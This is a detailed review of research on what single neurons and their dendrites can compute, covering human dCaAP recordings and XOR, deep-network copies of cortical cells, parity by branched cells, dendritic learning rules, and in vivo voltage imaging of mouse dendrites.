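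*Non-linear Neurons with Human-like Apical Dendrite Activations* (2020) proves that a single artificial neuron can also label all four XOR cases correctly if its output function has a shape based on these recordings. *Higher order definition of causality by optimally conditioned transfer entropy* (2024) describes how image-processing programs find edges by applying XOR to pairs of neighbouring pixels, with a positive result marking an edge.

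The narrow band also makes the computation fragile. In this example, each pathway on its own has to deliver between 1 and 1.27 times the threshold current. A pathway that delivered 1.4 times the threshold would produce a "no" even when it was the only one active. The mechanism also doesn't extend to parity with more than two inputs. With three pathways of equal strength, parity requires a "yes" when all three are active, but the response is even weaker then than with two. The dendrite would instead detect whether exactly one pathway is active, which is the same as parity only for two inputs.

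### Two pathways in a simulated cell

Gidon and colleagues simulated two sets of synapses in a computer model rather than stimulating them in a human cell. They built the model from the reconstructed shape of a layer 2/3 neuron and put the dCaAP at one point on its apical dendrite, 550 micrometres from the cell body. Two pathways each had 25 excitatory synapses in that region, and each synapse was active 20 times a second. Either pathway alone triggered full-sized dCaAPs, but when both were active, the dCaAPs were much smaller.

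The shrinkage was an assumption of this model. The rest of the dendrite was passive, and the dCaAP was a current that switched on when the local voltage crossed −36 millivolts and that a formula made weaker at higher voltages. Papoutsi and Gidon's public code for the simulation lists sodium and potassium currents but no calcium current. The simulation therefore shows that two groups of synapses can drive a dendrite past the peak if dCaAPs shrink, but it adds no evidence that they do shrink. That result was not certain beforehand, because synapses deliver less current as the voltage rises, while an electrode can keep injecting the same amount.

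When Gidon and colleagues added 20 inhibitory synapses to the same region, the dCaAPs recovered even with both pathways active, because inhibition brought the voltage back towards the peak of the curve. Whether a real dendrite responds when both pathways are active might therefore depend on how much inhibition it receives.

In the independent commentary *Are Human Dendrites Different?*, Fişek and Häusser (2020) describe the model as simplified and conclude that such dendrites can implement XOR "in principle". Besides the two pathways, the model had only 100 background synapses, whereas a layer 2/3 pyramidal cell in the human temporal cortex receives around 20,000 synapses, according to an estimate cited in *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*.

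### From the dendrite to the cell body

A downstream neuron can pass on the result of an XOR computation only if the result affects its firing. In 20 of the 37 cells that Gidon and colleagues classified, dCaAPs stayed in the dendrite and did not make the cell fire. In the other 17, each dCaAP triggered exactly one spike, sometimes after a delay of up to 117 milliseconds. The recording sites in these 17 cells were closer to the cell body on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

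Stronger dendritic current can reduce a neuron's firing. In one cell, dendritic currents of 260 and 275 picoamperes produced spikes at the cell body, while weaker and stronger currents produced none. When Gidon and colleagues injected current into the cell body instead, more current produced more spikes, as usual. But they saw firing decrease with stronger dendritic current in only four of the 12 cells in which dCaAPs came repeatedly and triggered spikes. The 0.39 figure came from 12 dendrites in the other group, in which dCaAPs did not make the cell fire. The best measurements of dCaAPs shrinking and the evidence that this shrinkage can reduce firing therefore come from different cells.

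In the simulation, too, the XOR output was less clear at the cell body than in the dendrite. To study the cell's firing, Gidon and colleagues moved the dCaAP to 287 micrometres from the cell body and made it larger. The cell fired 1.7 times a second with one pathway active and 0.54 times a second with both, a drop of about two thirds. To compute XOR as a yes-or-no function, it should not fire at all when both are active. At such low rates, one second of firing would often be too little to tell the two cases apart.

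Inputs that bypass the apical dendrite could also prevent the cell from computing XOR. In Gidon and colleagues' summary of the cell, the apical dendrite acts as an XOR gate, but the cell body acts as an OR gate, firing for either input or both. If the same two signals also reached the cell body strongly by another route, they could make the cell fire when both are active, even though XOR requires it to stay silent in that case.

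### Injected current and natural input

Steady current from an electrode poorly imitates thousands of synapses switching on and off. Gidon and colleagues partly addressed this by injecting brief currents shaped like a burst of synaptic input, which rose over about 20 milliseconds and decayed over about 80. These currents also triggered dCaAPs. In the example they show, stronger currents made the dCaAP smaller, and the cell stopped firing.

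The tissue is another source of uncertainty. The 30 patients were 15 to 68 years old, and 27 of them had epilepsy. All 27 had recently taken anti-epileptic drugs, and most had taken at least two. Fişek and Häusser point out that human samples are too rare for researchers to control properly for disease, drug history, age or brain area.

Nobody knows how often dCaAPs occur in a working human brain. Matthew Larkum, the study's senior researcher, acknowledged a lack of information about how these dendrites operate "when the whole brain is active", according to a news item from ECN Berlin, a neuroscience centre. Fişek and Häusser write that recording from human dendrites in a living brain would pose considerable practical and ethical challenges.

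### Other recordings in humans and rats

A second group found something different in the same type of cell. *High-fidelity dendritic sodium spike generation in human layer 2/3 neocortical pyramidal neurons* (2022) reports simultaneous recordings from the cell bodies and apical dendrites of human and rat neurons in the temporal cortex. In both species, excitatory input to the dendrite triggered spikes carried by sodium channels. The abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *New Window Into Brain's Computational Function*, describes spikes that occurred across a wide range of input strengths and travelled reliably towards the cell body. Such spikes would help distant inputs affect the cell body, but XOR needs spikes that occur only within a narrow range of input strengths.

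Both sets of results could be right if human cells vary or if a dendrite can produce both kinds of spike, but dCaAPs cannot be assumed to be the normal response of a human layer 2/3 dendrite. Testa-Silva, Rosier and colleagues (2022) found that human pyramidal cells generate NMDA spikes less readily than rodent cells do, and provided evidence that this is because human dendrites are wider. Estimates from rodent NMDA spikes of what branches can compute may therefore not apply directly to human cells.

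The closest match to dCaAPs comes from the rat hippocampus. Magó, Kis and colleagues (2021), in *Distinct dendritic Ca2+ spike forms produce opposing input-output transformations in rat CA3*, recorded from the apical dendrites of CA3 pyramidal cells. In 53% of 70 dendrites, they found fast calcium-dependent spikes that began in the dendrite and shrank as the injected current increased. The decay constant was 0.47 (0.39 in the human cells), so at twice the threshold current a spike would be about 12% as tall as at threshold. In six of 12 dendrites, these spikes became less likely to make the cell fire as the current rose. In the other six, the probability of firing stayed at 0 or 1.

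Magó and colleagues triggered the spikes with synaptic input as well as with injected current. They used a laser to release glutamate at 20 neighbouring synapses, five times in quick succession, and saw the fast spikes in five of ten dendrites. They set the laser to produce input only moderately above threshold, so the experiment shows that synaptic input can start such a spike, but not whether more synaptic input would shrink it.

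The rat spikes involved sodium current as well as calcium current. Tetrodotoxin cut their average height from 27 to 8 millivolts, so sodium current normally supplied most of it. Gidon and colleagues' tests with the same drug show that dCaAPs can occur without sodium current, but they don't show whether sodium current usually makes dCaAPs larger.

These results weaken the idea that the falling response is unique to humans, but not all pyramidal cells show it. Magó and colleagues found no such spikes in 12 cells from CA1, the region whose cells inspired the two-layer model. Even in CA3, many dendrites produced a slower kind of calcium spike that made the cell fire in bursts.

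### A later model with a silent cell body

Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, examined whether XOR can be preserved when the signal reaches the cell body. They simulated three human layer 2/3 neurons of different shapes, using Gidon and colleagues' formula for the dCaAP current. Under that formula, a dCaAP that starts with the dendrite at −26 millivolts has about 43% of the current of one that starts at the threshold of −36 millivolts.

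When both pathways were active, their combined input held the dendrite at a high voltage, and each new dCaAP was small. The high voltage spread to the cell body and kept it from firing, a condition called depolarization block. With either pathway alone, the voltage stayed low enough for the cell to fire. Li and colleagues repeated the simulation with 20 random sequences of synaptic activity in each of several arrangements. The full XOR pattern appeared for 18 to 20 of the sequences in every arrangement, whether the synapses were close together or spread over several branches.

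Timing mattered much more. The pattern appeared when the synapses in each pathway were active at random, independent moments. When all the synapses in a pathway were active once, simultaneously, XOR failed in every arrangement because the voltage fell back before a block could develop. This seriously limits the result if the upstream neurons tend to fire together. Input strength also mattered. With 140 synapses, the cell kept firing when each received 10 inputs per second but was blocked at 40, which Li and colleagues describe as strong sustained input, not typical background activity.

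Li and colleagues' model takes the shrinking dCaAP from the earlier work, so it is not independent evidence that dCaAPs shrink. In Gidon and colleagues' model, the cell fires less because the dCaAPs become too small to bring the cell body to threshold, whereas in Li and colleagues' model, the cell body is stuck at a voltage too high for it to fire. Recording the cell body's voltage while stimulating two groups of synapses, separately and then together, could distinguish these explanations and would also test directly whether a human neuron can compute XOR. Li and colleagues say their account still needs this kind of validation in real neurons.

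## A single cortical cell model trained on parity and image tasks

In Gidon and colleagues' simulated cell, the exclusive-or response depended on two input pathways that the researchers had placed to suit the dendrite. In June 2026, a group at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem instead used a training procedure to choose the synapses of a detailed simulated neuron, which learned to classify images and sounds and to compute the parity of ten inputs. The training uses an artificial neural network that imitates the cell. The group first built such a network to measure how complicated a neuron's behaviour is.

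### Copying a cell with a deep network

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, used a detailed simulation of a layer 5 pyramidal cell in rat cortex. They sent random spikes to excitatory and inhibitory synapses across its dendrites and recorded the voltage and spikes at the cell body. They trained artificial networks to predict from the same input whether the cell would fire in each millisecond.

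In the first test, a single artificial unit was enough to model a point neuron with 100 synapses. The unit took a weighted sum of the spikes that had reached each synapse in each of the past 80 milliseconds, using 8,000 weights that gave older spikes less influence. A linear readout of recent input therefore describes a point neuron almost completely.

The layer 5 cell was much harder to copy. Beniaguev and colleagues got a good fit only with a temporal convolutional network that had seven layers of 128 units, each layer combining signals from a sliding window of recent time. Its AUC for predicting spikes was 0.991, which means that it rated a random millisecond with a spike as more likely to contain one than a random millisecond without a spike 99.1% of the time. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the required depth as five to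 eight layers. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a summary from the university's brain research centre, puts the size at 600 to 900 point neurons.

Beniaguev and colleagues then removed the NMDA receptors, whose current lets nearby synapses amplify each other, and left only AMPA receptors at the excitatory synapses. With this change, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units did just as well. A single unit still failed, so the cell was not a point neuron even without NMDA receptors. One hidden layer of four units was also enough for a single branch with nine synapses and NMDA receptors, and only the whole dendritic tree with NMDA receptors needed a deep network.

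NMDA receptors add a slow current as well as a nonlinearity. In this simulation, their current decayed with a time constant of 70 milliseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for AMPA current. Removing them also shortened how long past input affects the cell, and some of the seven layers may have been needed to track that input.

### Smaller copies of a cortical cell

Beniaguev and colleagues describe the size of their convolutional network as an upper bound, because they tried only two kinds of network and training may have missed a smaller solution. The model in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) uses a few thousand adjustable parameters to match the spikes of a detailed layer 5 pyramidal cell model, while the convolutional network needed millions.

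The saving comes from memory. An Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron has a set of memory units, and at each time step a small network combines the new synaptic input with their current contents to compute an update. Each memory unit then changes according to

new value = λ · old value + (1 − λ) · update, with λ = e^(−Δt/τ)

where Δt is the length of the time step and τ sets how slowly the unit forgets. The units have different values of τ, so some hold on to the last few milliseconds of input and others to a much longer period. A convolutional network has no such memory and must work out the cell's present state from the raw input history every time. An ELM neuron carries the state forward, much as a real cell does in its membrane voltages and open channels.

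The number of layers therefore depends heavily on the design of the copy, but both results support the conclusion that one weighted sum of recent input is not enough to reproduce the cell. "Seven layers" does not mean that a cortical cell performs seven weighted sums in a row. A small recurrent copy does not show that the cell is shallow either, because the copy passes its state through the same small network thousands of times for every few seconds of input.

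A complicated response to random input may also be of little use for a task. *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell* trained the excitatory synapses of the same layer 5 cell model with the perceptron algorithm, a standard way of fitting a linear readout. The cell performed about as well as a point neuron on two kinds of pattern classification.

### Human and rat neurons

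Instead of asking how deep a network must be, one can fix its depth and measure how well it copies different cells. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, did this for 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal cell models, using a three-layer network. The final version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026. Their Functional Complexity Index turns the network's AUC into a score:

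index = log₁₀( 1000 · (1 − AUC) ) / 2

An AUC of 0.999 gives an index of 0, and an AUC of 0.9 gives 1. The human cells averaged 0.38 and the rat cells 0.22. The group's data page on Hugging Face, *FCI neuron TCNs*, lists every cell's published score. The lowest human score is above the highest rat score.

The difference between human and rat cells is consistent but small in absolute terms. The average scores convert back to AUCs of about 0.994 (human) and 0.997 (rat). The network wrongly ranks about six in every thousand pairs of moments for a human cell and three for a rat cell. It scored above 0.99 on all 24 cells, so a three-layer network closely reproduces even the human models. Dolan (2026), in *The secret to human cognition*, notes that a shallower or deeper network could shrink the differences between cells.

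Across the 24 cells, the total area of the dendrites accounted for 74% of the variance in the index. When Aizenbud and colleagues gave every cell rat synapses, the human cells still scored higher, but the gap narrowed. The full gap therefore depends on their assumption that human synapses have more NMDA conductance and a steeper response to voltage. Testa-Silva and colleagues found that human cells generated NMDA spikes less readily, which complicates this assumption. The models also had passive dendrites, without the calcium spikes that Gidon and colleagues recorded.

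The university's press release, *The Secret of Human Intelligence* (Steigman, 2026), compares human neurons with those of "other mammals", but the only other mammal in the study was the rat. The release also says that a human neuron can tell cats from dogs. The index measures only how hard a cell's response to random input is to predict, and does not test this or any other task.

### Training on images

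Jones and Kording (2020), in *Can Single Neurons Solve MNIST?*, tested a dendrite-like model on image tasks. Their model neuron is a tree of small units. Most units compute a weighted sum of two inputs and apply a simple nonlinearity. The last unit gives a yes-or-no answer. From each of seven image collections, they picked the two classes that a linear classifier was worst at separating.

On handwritten 3s and 5s, one tree was right 92% of the time and the linear classifier was right 88% of the time. Thirty-two trees that all received the same pixels and fed the same cell body reached 96%, close to the 97% of a conventional two-layer network of about the same size. The benefit varied widely between image sets. On small colour photographs, where guessing gives 50%, the linear classifier got 53%, one tree 56% and 32 trees 58%. On a second set of handwritten digits, one tree did no better than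 the linear classifier.

Repeating the inputs has some biological basis, because one neuron often makes several synapses on another. But Jones and Kording cite an estimate of about four, far fewer than 32. Their units are also much simpler than real dendrites, and any connection can take a positive or negative weight.

### Training through a digital twin

*What can a neuron compute* (2026) trains a biophysically detailed model, again of a rat layer 5 pyramidal cell. Beniaguev and colleagues had suggested the idea in their earlier work: once a network copies the cell accurately, researchers can use the copy to find synapses that make the cell perform a task. The method, called TwinProp, works in four steps:

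1. Train a deep network to reproduce the cell's output with millisecond accuracy. This is the cell's digital twin.
2. Keep the twin's internal weights fixed, because they stand for the cell's own physics.
3. Run the task through the twin, and use backpropagation to calculate how a small change in each synapse's strength or position on the dendrites would affect the errors. Adjust the synapses accordingly, and repeat.
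4. Give the resulting synapses to the detailed cell model and test whether it performs the task.

The last step is important because training could produce a solution that relies on a small inaccuracy in the twin and would fail in the detailed model.

The trained cell was much more accurate than two kinds of point neuron at classifying natural images and sounds. The point neurons were a perceptron and a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which sums its inputs over time as earlier ones fade. The trained cell also solved XOR, 10-bit parity and randomly chosen yes-or-no functions of many inputs.

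Parity is true when an odd number of inputs are on. If all input patterns are equally common, a linear readout can do only somewhat better on parity than the 50% expected from guessing. With four inputs, a readout that outputs "odd" whenever at most one input is on is right about the four patterns with one input on, the six with two and the one with all four. That makes 11 of 16 patterns, or 69%, and no choice of weights and threshold does better. With ten inputs, the maximum is 638 of 1,024 patterns, or 62%.

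*What can a neuron compute* reports that performance dropped markedly when the NMDA currents and the dendrites' other voltage-dependent mechanisms were removed, or when the dendritic structure was collapsed. On harder tasks, the model cell used nonlinearities spread more widely across its dendrites. These tests link the dendrites to task performance, which the earlier work on copying the cell's response to random input could not do.

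### How branches can compute parity

A small hand-built example shows how a branched cell can compute parity, though training may find a different solution. Each of four inputs has two lines to the cell, one active when the input is on and one active when it is off. All synapses are excitatory with a weight of 1. The "on" lines contact branches A and B, and the "off" lines contact branches C and D. A produces a dendritic spike if at least one input is on, and B if at least three are on. C produces one if at least three inputs are off, and D if at least one is off. Each dendritic spike adds 1 at the cell body, and the cell fires if the sum reaches 3.

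| Inputs on | Odd? | A | B | C | D | Sum at cell body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | no | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | no | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The same scheme computes 10-bit parity with ten branches. Five have thresholds of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 "on" lines, the other five have the same thresholds for "off" lines, and the cell fires when six branches are active. The "no" patterns activate five branches, so the cell has to distinguish six dendritic spikes from five, which leaves less room for noise than distinguishing three from two.

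The "off" lines do not help a linear readout. If an input is x, its "off" line is 1 − x, and giving that line a weight w only subtracts w from the input's existing weight and adds a constant. The branched cell needs the "off" lines, because it could not compute even XOR with excitatory "on" lines alone. In a brain, the "off" signal would have to come from upstream neurons that fire when the input is absent. So even a cell with powerful dendrites depends on the upstream area to provide signals in a suitable form.

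A cell's size also limits what it can learn. *Bounds on the computational complexity of neurons due to dendritic morphology* tested simplified dendritic trees on random yes-or-no functions. The trees could learn most functions up to a certain number of inputs, but could not learn most functions with more. The overall size of the tree best predicted this limit. Trees shaped like basal dendrites were more likely to learn a given function, while trees shaped like apical dendrites were quicker to retrain from one function to another.

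### Learning without a digital twin

TwinProp shows that some set of synapses would make the cell compute 10-bit parity. But a real neuron has no twin to run backpropagation through, so a brain might have no way to find those synapses, or it might have no use for them.

In *A synaptic learning rule for exploiting nonlinear dendritic computation*, Bicknell and Häusser (2021) simulated a layer 2/3 pyramidal cell from mouse visual cortex, with 800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory synapses scattered at random over its dendrites. Learning could change a synapse's strength but not its position, whereas TwinProp optimises both.

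To improve the cell's output, a learning rule needs to know how much each synapse affects the voltage at the cell body. Bicknell and Häusser derived equations for this, but solving them requires information from the whole dendritic tree, which no single synapse has. So they looked for an approximation. Two quantities available at the synapse itself accounted for about 90% of the variance in its effect:

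- how long before the cell's spike the synapse was active
- the voltage in the surrounding dendrite at the time of the spike.

The local voltage is so informative because it reflects the activity of neighbouring synapses. In the cell with NMDA receptors, changing a synapse's strength had the most effect when the local voltage was between about −40 and −30 millivolts, where the NMDA current is most sensitive to voltage. A rule that uses local voltage can therefore lead synapses that are active together to trigger the branch's nonlinearity, which the perceptron rule does not take into account.

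With this rule, the simulated cell learned a feature-binding task similar to the fruit example without needing targeted wiring. This is good evidence that local signals can be enough to train nonlinear dendrites, at least in simulation, but feature binding is much easier than 10-bit parity. Like Lauditi and colleagues' training, the rule needs a signal indicating whether the cell should have fired.

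Rutgers CABM's *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* (2026) describes a proposal by Galloni and colleagues for where such a signal might come from. In their model, higher areas send learning targets to lower ones, dendritic inhibition controls when synapses can change, and those changes follow learning rules observed in real neurons.

There is little evidence on whether brains use this capacity. A researcher interviewed in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Smarter wiring* (2026) said that nobody has yet seen evidence of a complex function that a brain could not solve without dendrites. That is not surprising, because a network of point neurons can also compute parity. Dendrites may let the brain compute the same functions with fewer neurons.

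### Complex units or more units

Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, studied this trade-off in artificial networks built from ELM neurons. They counted a network's cost in adjustable parameters:

P = N · (kₑ + k_c)

Here N is the number of neurons, kₑ is the number of parameters inside each neuron, and k_c is the number of parameters for its incoming connections. For a fixed P, a network with more complex neurons has fewer of them.

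One task was to add two spoken digits, which the network received as simulated spikes from the ear. The other was to predict the next character in text from Wikipedia. Adding neurons or making each one more complex improved performance. But when the total number of parameters was fixed, the best networks on both tasks had a moderate number of moderately complex neurons. Networks with many very simple neurons or a few very complex ones did poorly. On the text task, the best layer had 512 neurons with 15 memory units each. When Spieler and colleagues quadrupled the number of parameters, both figures rose, to 1,024 neurons with 25 memory units each.

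They explain the optimum with a model in which each neuron sends a noisy version of some useful signal. Extra parameters inside a neuron reduce its noise, but only to a minimum level. Extra neurons add signals, but these increasingly overlap with the existing ones. On the digit task, the optimum was sharper when the neurons could send only all-or-none spikes.

This gives a reason why a brain might have neurons that do more than add up their inputs, even if simpler ones could produce the same results. It doesn't establish how complex a cortical neuron should be, because the best complexity depends on the budget, and a brain is limited by energy and space as well as adjustable connections. The benefit of complex neurons may also depend on how they are wired. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) uses the same kind of network to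 study how the complexity of the neurons affects the benefit of matching each neuron's inputs to the layout of the sensory signal.

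## Voltage recordings from dendrites in living animals

A trained cell model shows what a neuron could compute if the right inputs reached the right synapses, but not which inputs it receives while an animal is doing something. Those inputs matter because a branch departs from simple addition only when enough of its synapses are active together. Experiments in slices leave the same gap, because slicing cuts many of the fibres that normally bring input to a cell, and the experimenter chooses which synapses to stimulate and how strongly. Wong-Campos, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Voltage dynamics of cortical dendrites in vivo*, add that the electrical state of dendrites and their channels may differ substantially between a slice and a living brain, where it also depends on whether the animal is asleep, resting or active.

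### Calcium imaging and voltage imaging

Much of the work on dendrites in living animals uses calcium imaging. Researchers make neurons produce a protein that glows more brightly when it binds calcium, then watch the cells through a microscope. Calcium flows into a dendrite during strong electrical events, so a flash suggests that one has just happened. But calcium signals are about 100 times slower than the voltage events behind them, and smaller voltage changes may produce no detectable calcium (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *A dendrite-resolved, in vivo transfer function from spike patterns to dendritic Ca2+*). Calcium imaging also misses the dips in voltage that inhibition causes (reviewed in *Voltage imaging as a window into neural computation*).

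Calcium signals can make branches look more independent than they are. Calcium channels open steeply as the voltage rises, so a small voltage difference between two branches can let calcium into one and not the other. Calcium also spreads slowly along a dendrite. Wong-Campos and colleagues estimate that it diffuses about 2 micrometres during a 100-millisecond event, while a voltage change spreads about 200 micrometres. When Wu and colleagues measured both signals at once in mice, the voltages in distant branches of the same cell were highly correlated, and the calcium signals were significantly less so.

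Voltage imaging uses an indicator whose brightness follows the membrane voltage itself. At up to 1,000 images a second, it can show single spikes and the smaller voltage changes between them. The bright light it requires gradually destroys the indicator, which limits how long a recording can last, and the high speed limits how many cells can be recorded at once.

### Dendritic spikes in mouse visual cortex

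In *Dendritic spikes enhance stimulus selectivity in cortical neurons in vivo* (2013), Smith, Smith and colleagues recorded dendritic voltage directly, before fast voltage imaging of whole dendritic trees was possible. They attached glass pipettes to dendrites about 2 micrometres thick on layer 2/3 pyramidal cells in the visual cortex of lightly anaesthetised and awake mice. The mice saw moving stripes in eight orientations.

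In dendrites more than 75 micrometres from the cell body, the stripes triggered bursts of fast sodium spikes on top of a slower rise in voltage. The bursts were strongest for particular orientations. Spikes from the cell body also travel back into the dendrites, so Smith and colleagues had to show that the bursts were not just copies of the cell's own output. They had several kinds of evidence:

- Spikes within bursts rose gradually, as spikes do near the place where they start. Isolated spikes had the sharp onset of spikes that have travelled from elsewhere.
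- A dendritic burst of four or five spikes came with only as much calcium at the cell body as a single spike there normally produces.
- Lowering the dendrite's voltage with a steady current reduced the bursts more than it reduced the isolated spikes.

They then tested whether these events affect the cell's orientation selectivity. Lowering the cell's voltage enough to prevent dendritic spikes made the voltage at the cell body less selective but did not change its preferred orientation. In another experiment, the pipette contained a drug that blocks NMDA receptors from inside the cell. As the drug spread through the dendrites of five cells, an index of how selectively the cells fired fell from 0.82 to 0.45. The drug affected only the recorded cell, so that cell's inputs should have been as selective as before.

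This is good evidence that dendritic mechanisms shape a cell's response to natural input, but it doesn't show that the cell computes something a linear readout could not. A point neuron can also prefer one orientation if it gives large weights to inputs that prefer that orientation. Blocking NMDA receptors removes some of the cell's excitatory current along with the nonlinearity, so the drug experiment cannot fully separate their effects.

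### Shared voltage in the barrel cortex

Wong-Campos and colleagues studied the same general type of cell, layer 2/3 pyramidal neurons, in the barrel cortex, which processes touch from a mouse's whiskers. They used two cameras focused at different depths to record voltage from the cell body and several dendrites at once, which Smith and colleagues could not do with a single pipette. The neurons carried a light-sensitive channel, so the researchers could excite a chosen part of the cell with a spot of blue light.

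They recorded spontaneous activity in three to five branches at once, first comparing the small voltage changes that occur between spikes:

| | Anaesthetised | Awake |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between branches more than 300 micrometres apart | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Estimated ceiling if the voltages were identical | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Local dendritic events per minute | 0.67 | 3.25 |
| Spikes travelling back from the cell body, per minute | 2.8 | 77 |

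The ceiling is below 1 because the number of photons reaching the camera varies randomly, so two identical voltages would give slightly different recordings. Dividing by the ceiling roughly corrects for this noise and raises the correlation between distant branches to about 0.78 under anaesthesia and 0.59 in awake mice. Squaring 0.59 gives 0.35, so in awake mice one branch's voltage accounts for about a third of the variance in a distant branch's. Wong-Campos and colleagues describe the voltage as largely shared throughout the apical dendrites. That description fits anaesthetised mice, and nearby branches in awake mice, better than it fits distant branches in awake mice.

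Their result for fast spikes is clearer. The local events in the table lasted less than 5 milliseconds and occurred in one branch without a spike at the cell body or in other branches. None of them triggered a spike at the cell body. These local events were far less common than spikes travelling from the cell body into the dendrites, although the counts cover only the branches in view and a whole cell probably produces more. The spikes from the cell body reached all the recorded branches, and their height tended to rise and fall together across them.

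Spike height also depended on the cell's recent firing. When the researchers used light to evoke a train of spikes, the first spike was about half as tall in distant dendrites as later ones. Wong-Campos and colleagues therefore suggest that fast dendritic excitation mainly controls how well the cell's output reaches its own synapses, where it can affect learning, and matters less for how the cell combines its inputs.

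Wong-Campos and colleagues limit this conclusion to anaesthesia and quiet wakefulness, and they don't attribute the correlations mainly to electrical coupling. In each of four neurons, they shone light on a single branch, and the response stayed mostly in that branch. Branches can therefore have different voltages, but in these conditions they usually receive similar input. The paper also cites earlier recordings from lightly anaesthetised rats in which the voltages of two neighbouring cells had a correlation of about 0.75. Since separate cells can be as closely correlated as two branches of one cell, a high correlation is weak evidence that the branches form a single electrical unit.

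Slow dendritic events may still affect the cell's firing. A puff of air on the whiskers raised the voltage in the dendrites for about 400 milliseconds, much longer than the puff, and the cell body fired a burst. The slow rise could be an NMDA spike, though continuing synaptic input could also contribute. If it is an NMDA spike, the response to input is nonlinear, but it covers much of the dendritic tree instead of a single branch.

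These findings are hard to reconcile with Smith and colleagues' local sodium spikes. The whisker puff also evoked fast dendritic spikes, but all those that Wong-Campos and colleagues detected started at the cell body. They suggest that the discrepancy may come from differences between the two cortical areas or from the recording methods. Smith and colleagues had to infer the cell body's spikes from calcium, whereas voltage imaging shows the order of events directly. But voltage imaging can detect local spikes only in the branches it covers, and a pipette gives a cleaner signal from its one site.

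Two other studies recorded from mouse cortex. *Designer indicators for two-photon recording of subthreshold voltage dynamics* reports similar slow voltage changes in the cell bodies and apical dendrites of layer 5 cells as the animals' pupils widened and narrowed, a sign of changing alertness. Cornejo, Bouazza-Arostegui and colleagues (2026), in *Highly attenuated dendritic propagation of isolated synaptic potentials in vivo*, found that isolated synaptic inputs faded strongly on their way to the cell body, while several inputs together produced a measurable response there. This is compatible with a linear readout with small individual weights. It would show a nonlinearity only if the joint response differed from the sum of the separate responses.

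### CA3 cells during navigation

*Parallel independent voltage computing along dendrites of CA3 pyramidal neurons* (Noguchi, Terada and colleagues, July 2026), from a group led by Attila Losonczy, reported very different results from the hippocampus. The group imaged voltage along the dendrites and cell bodies of CA3 cells while mice moved through a virtual environment and received water at certain locations. The microscope corrected for the animals' movements in three dimensions. Many of the cells were place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular location.

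The relation between dendrites and cell body depended on what had changed in the task:

- **Familiar environment:** activity in the dendrites generally matched activity in the cell body, according to UT Southwestern's *Dendrites may be key to learning and memory, study suggests* (2026).
- **Reward moved:** the cell body quickly adjusted, but some dendrites kept their earlier pattern. Mesa (2026), in *Dendrites compute independently of cell body*, reports that dendrites near the cell body changed faster than distant ones.
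- **New environment:** distant dendrites changed first, and the cell body and nearby dendrites adopted the new pattern later.

Dendrites that had been active at the same locations also stayed coordinated during sharp-wave ripples, which are brief bursts of hippocampal activity, while the mice rested. Noguchi and colleagues conclude that the dendritic tree consists of multiple independent computational units, which can be coupled to the cell body or separate from it.

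The changing order is good evidence that distant branches do not simply copy the cell body. If all their activity came from spikes travelling back from the cell body, they could not show a new pattern before it did. But a branch can carry a different signal just because it receives different input, without doing any computation of its own. Gabrielle Girardeau, a neuroscientist not involved in the study, raised a version of this concern with Mesa. CA3 cells are densely connected to one another, so some of what looks like independent computation in one neuron's dendrites could come from the surrounding network. If the cells that send input to a distant branch have already adapted to the new environment, the branch will show the new pattern early even if it only adds up its inputs.

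Learning could also explain the order. Eilif Muller's group simulated cells in rat cortex and found that synapses near the cell body needed dozens of precisely timed pairings with spikes to strengthen, while distant synapses could strengthen without any spike if enough of them were active at once. The simulation was unpublished when Mesa described it, and it modelled a different brain region. Still, a rule like this would let distant branches adapt to a new environment before the cell body does. That difference in timing wouldn't show whether the branches combine their inputs nonlinearly.

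### Isolated dendritic events elsewhere in the hippocampus

Balind, Lükő and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct types of dendritic Ca2+ spikes in CA3 pyramidal neurons*, also studied CA3 cells in navigating mice, but with calcium imaging. They recorded 34 active cells in 15 mice that ran through virtual corridors for water. Calcium events in a dendrite usually coincided with events in the cell body, and the sizes of events were positively correlated between every pair of sites. The correlation weakened with distance, especially beyond about 100 micrometres.

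Some events were much larger in the dendrite than at the cell body, which suggests that they started in the dendrite. Balind and colleagues interpret the fast ones as local calcium spikes. The cell body was often more active for a while after these events, but this activity was not tied to the animal's location. Balind and colleagues also found slow, large events that covered the whole cell, some of which contributed to firing at particular places. The fast events may be the same kind that Magó and colleagues recorded in slices of rat CA3, which shrink as the input grows. If so, cells in living animals have one ingredient of the XOR mechanism, but calcium imaging does not show how the height of these spikes varies with their input.

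Isolated events were rarer in CA2, a small neighbouring area involved in social memory. Wu and colleagues imaged voltage and calcium together in 12 cells from nine mice as the animals walked along a virtual track. In two hours of recording, they saw 57 events confined to individual branches, all in four of the 12 cells. That is about one every two minutes per cell, compared with about 11 calcium events a minute at the cell body. They conclude that CA2 dendrites "typically do not act as autonomous calculators", at least in the conditions they measured.

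The branches still differed in how they responded to the cell's own spikes. Single spikes and short bursts produced no detectable calcium signal in the most distant dendrites. Bursts of four or more spikes produced one about 46% of the time, sometimes in one branch and not another. The branches that responded tended to have had a higher voltage in the 100 milliseconds before the burst, presumably because they had just received more input. The calcium response therefore combines local input and the cell's output nonlinearly. It probably selects which synapses change, so it may affect what the cell computes later more than what it computes at that moment.

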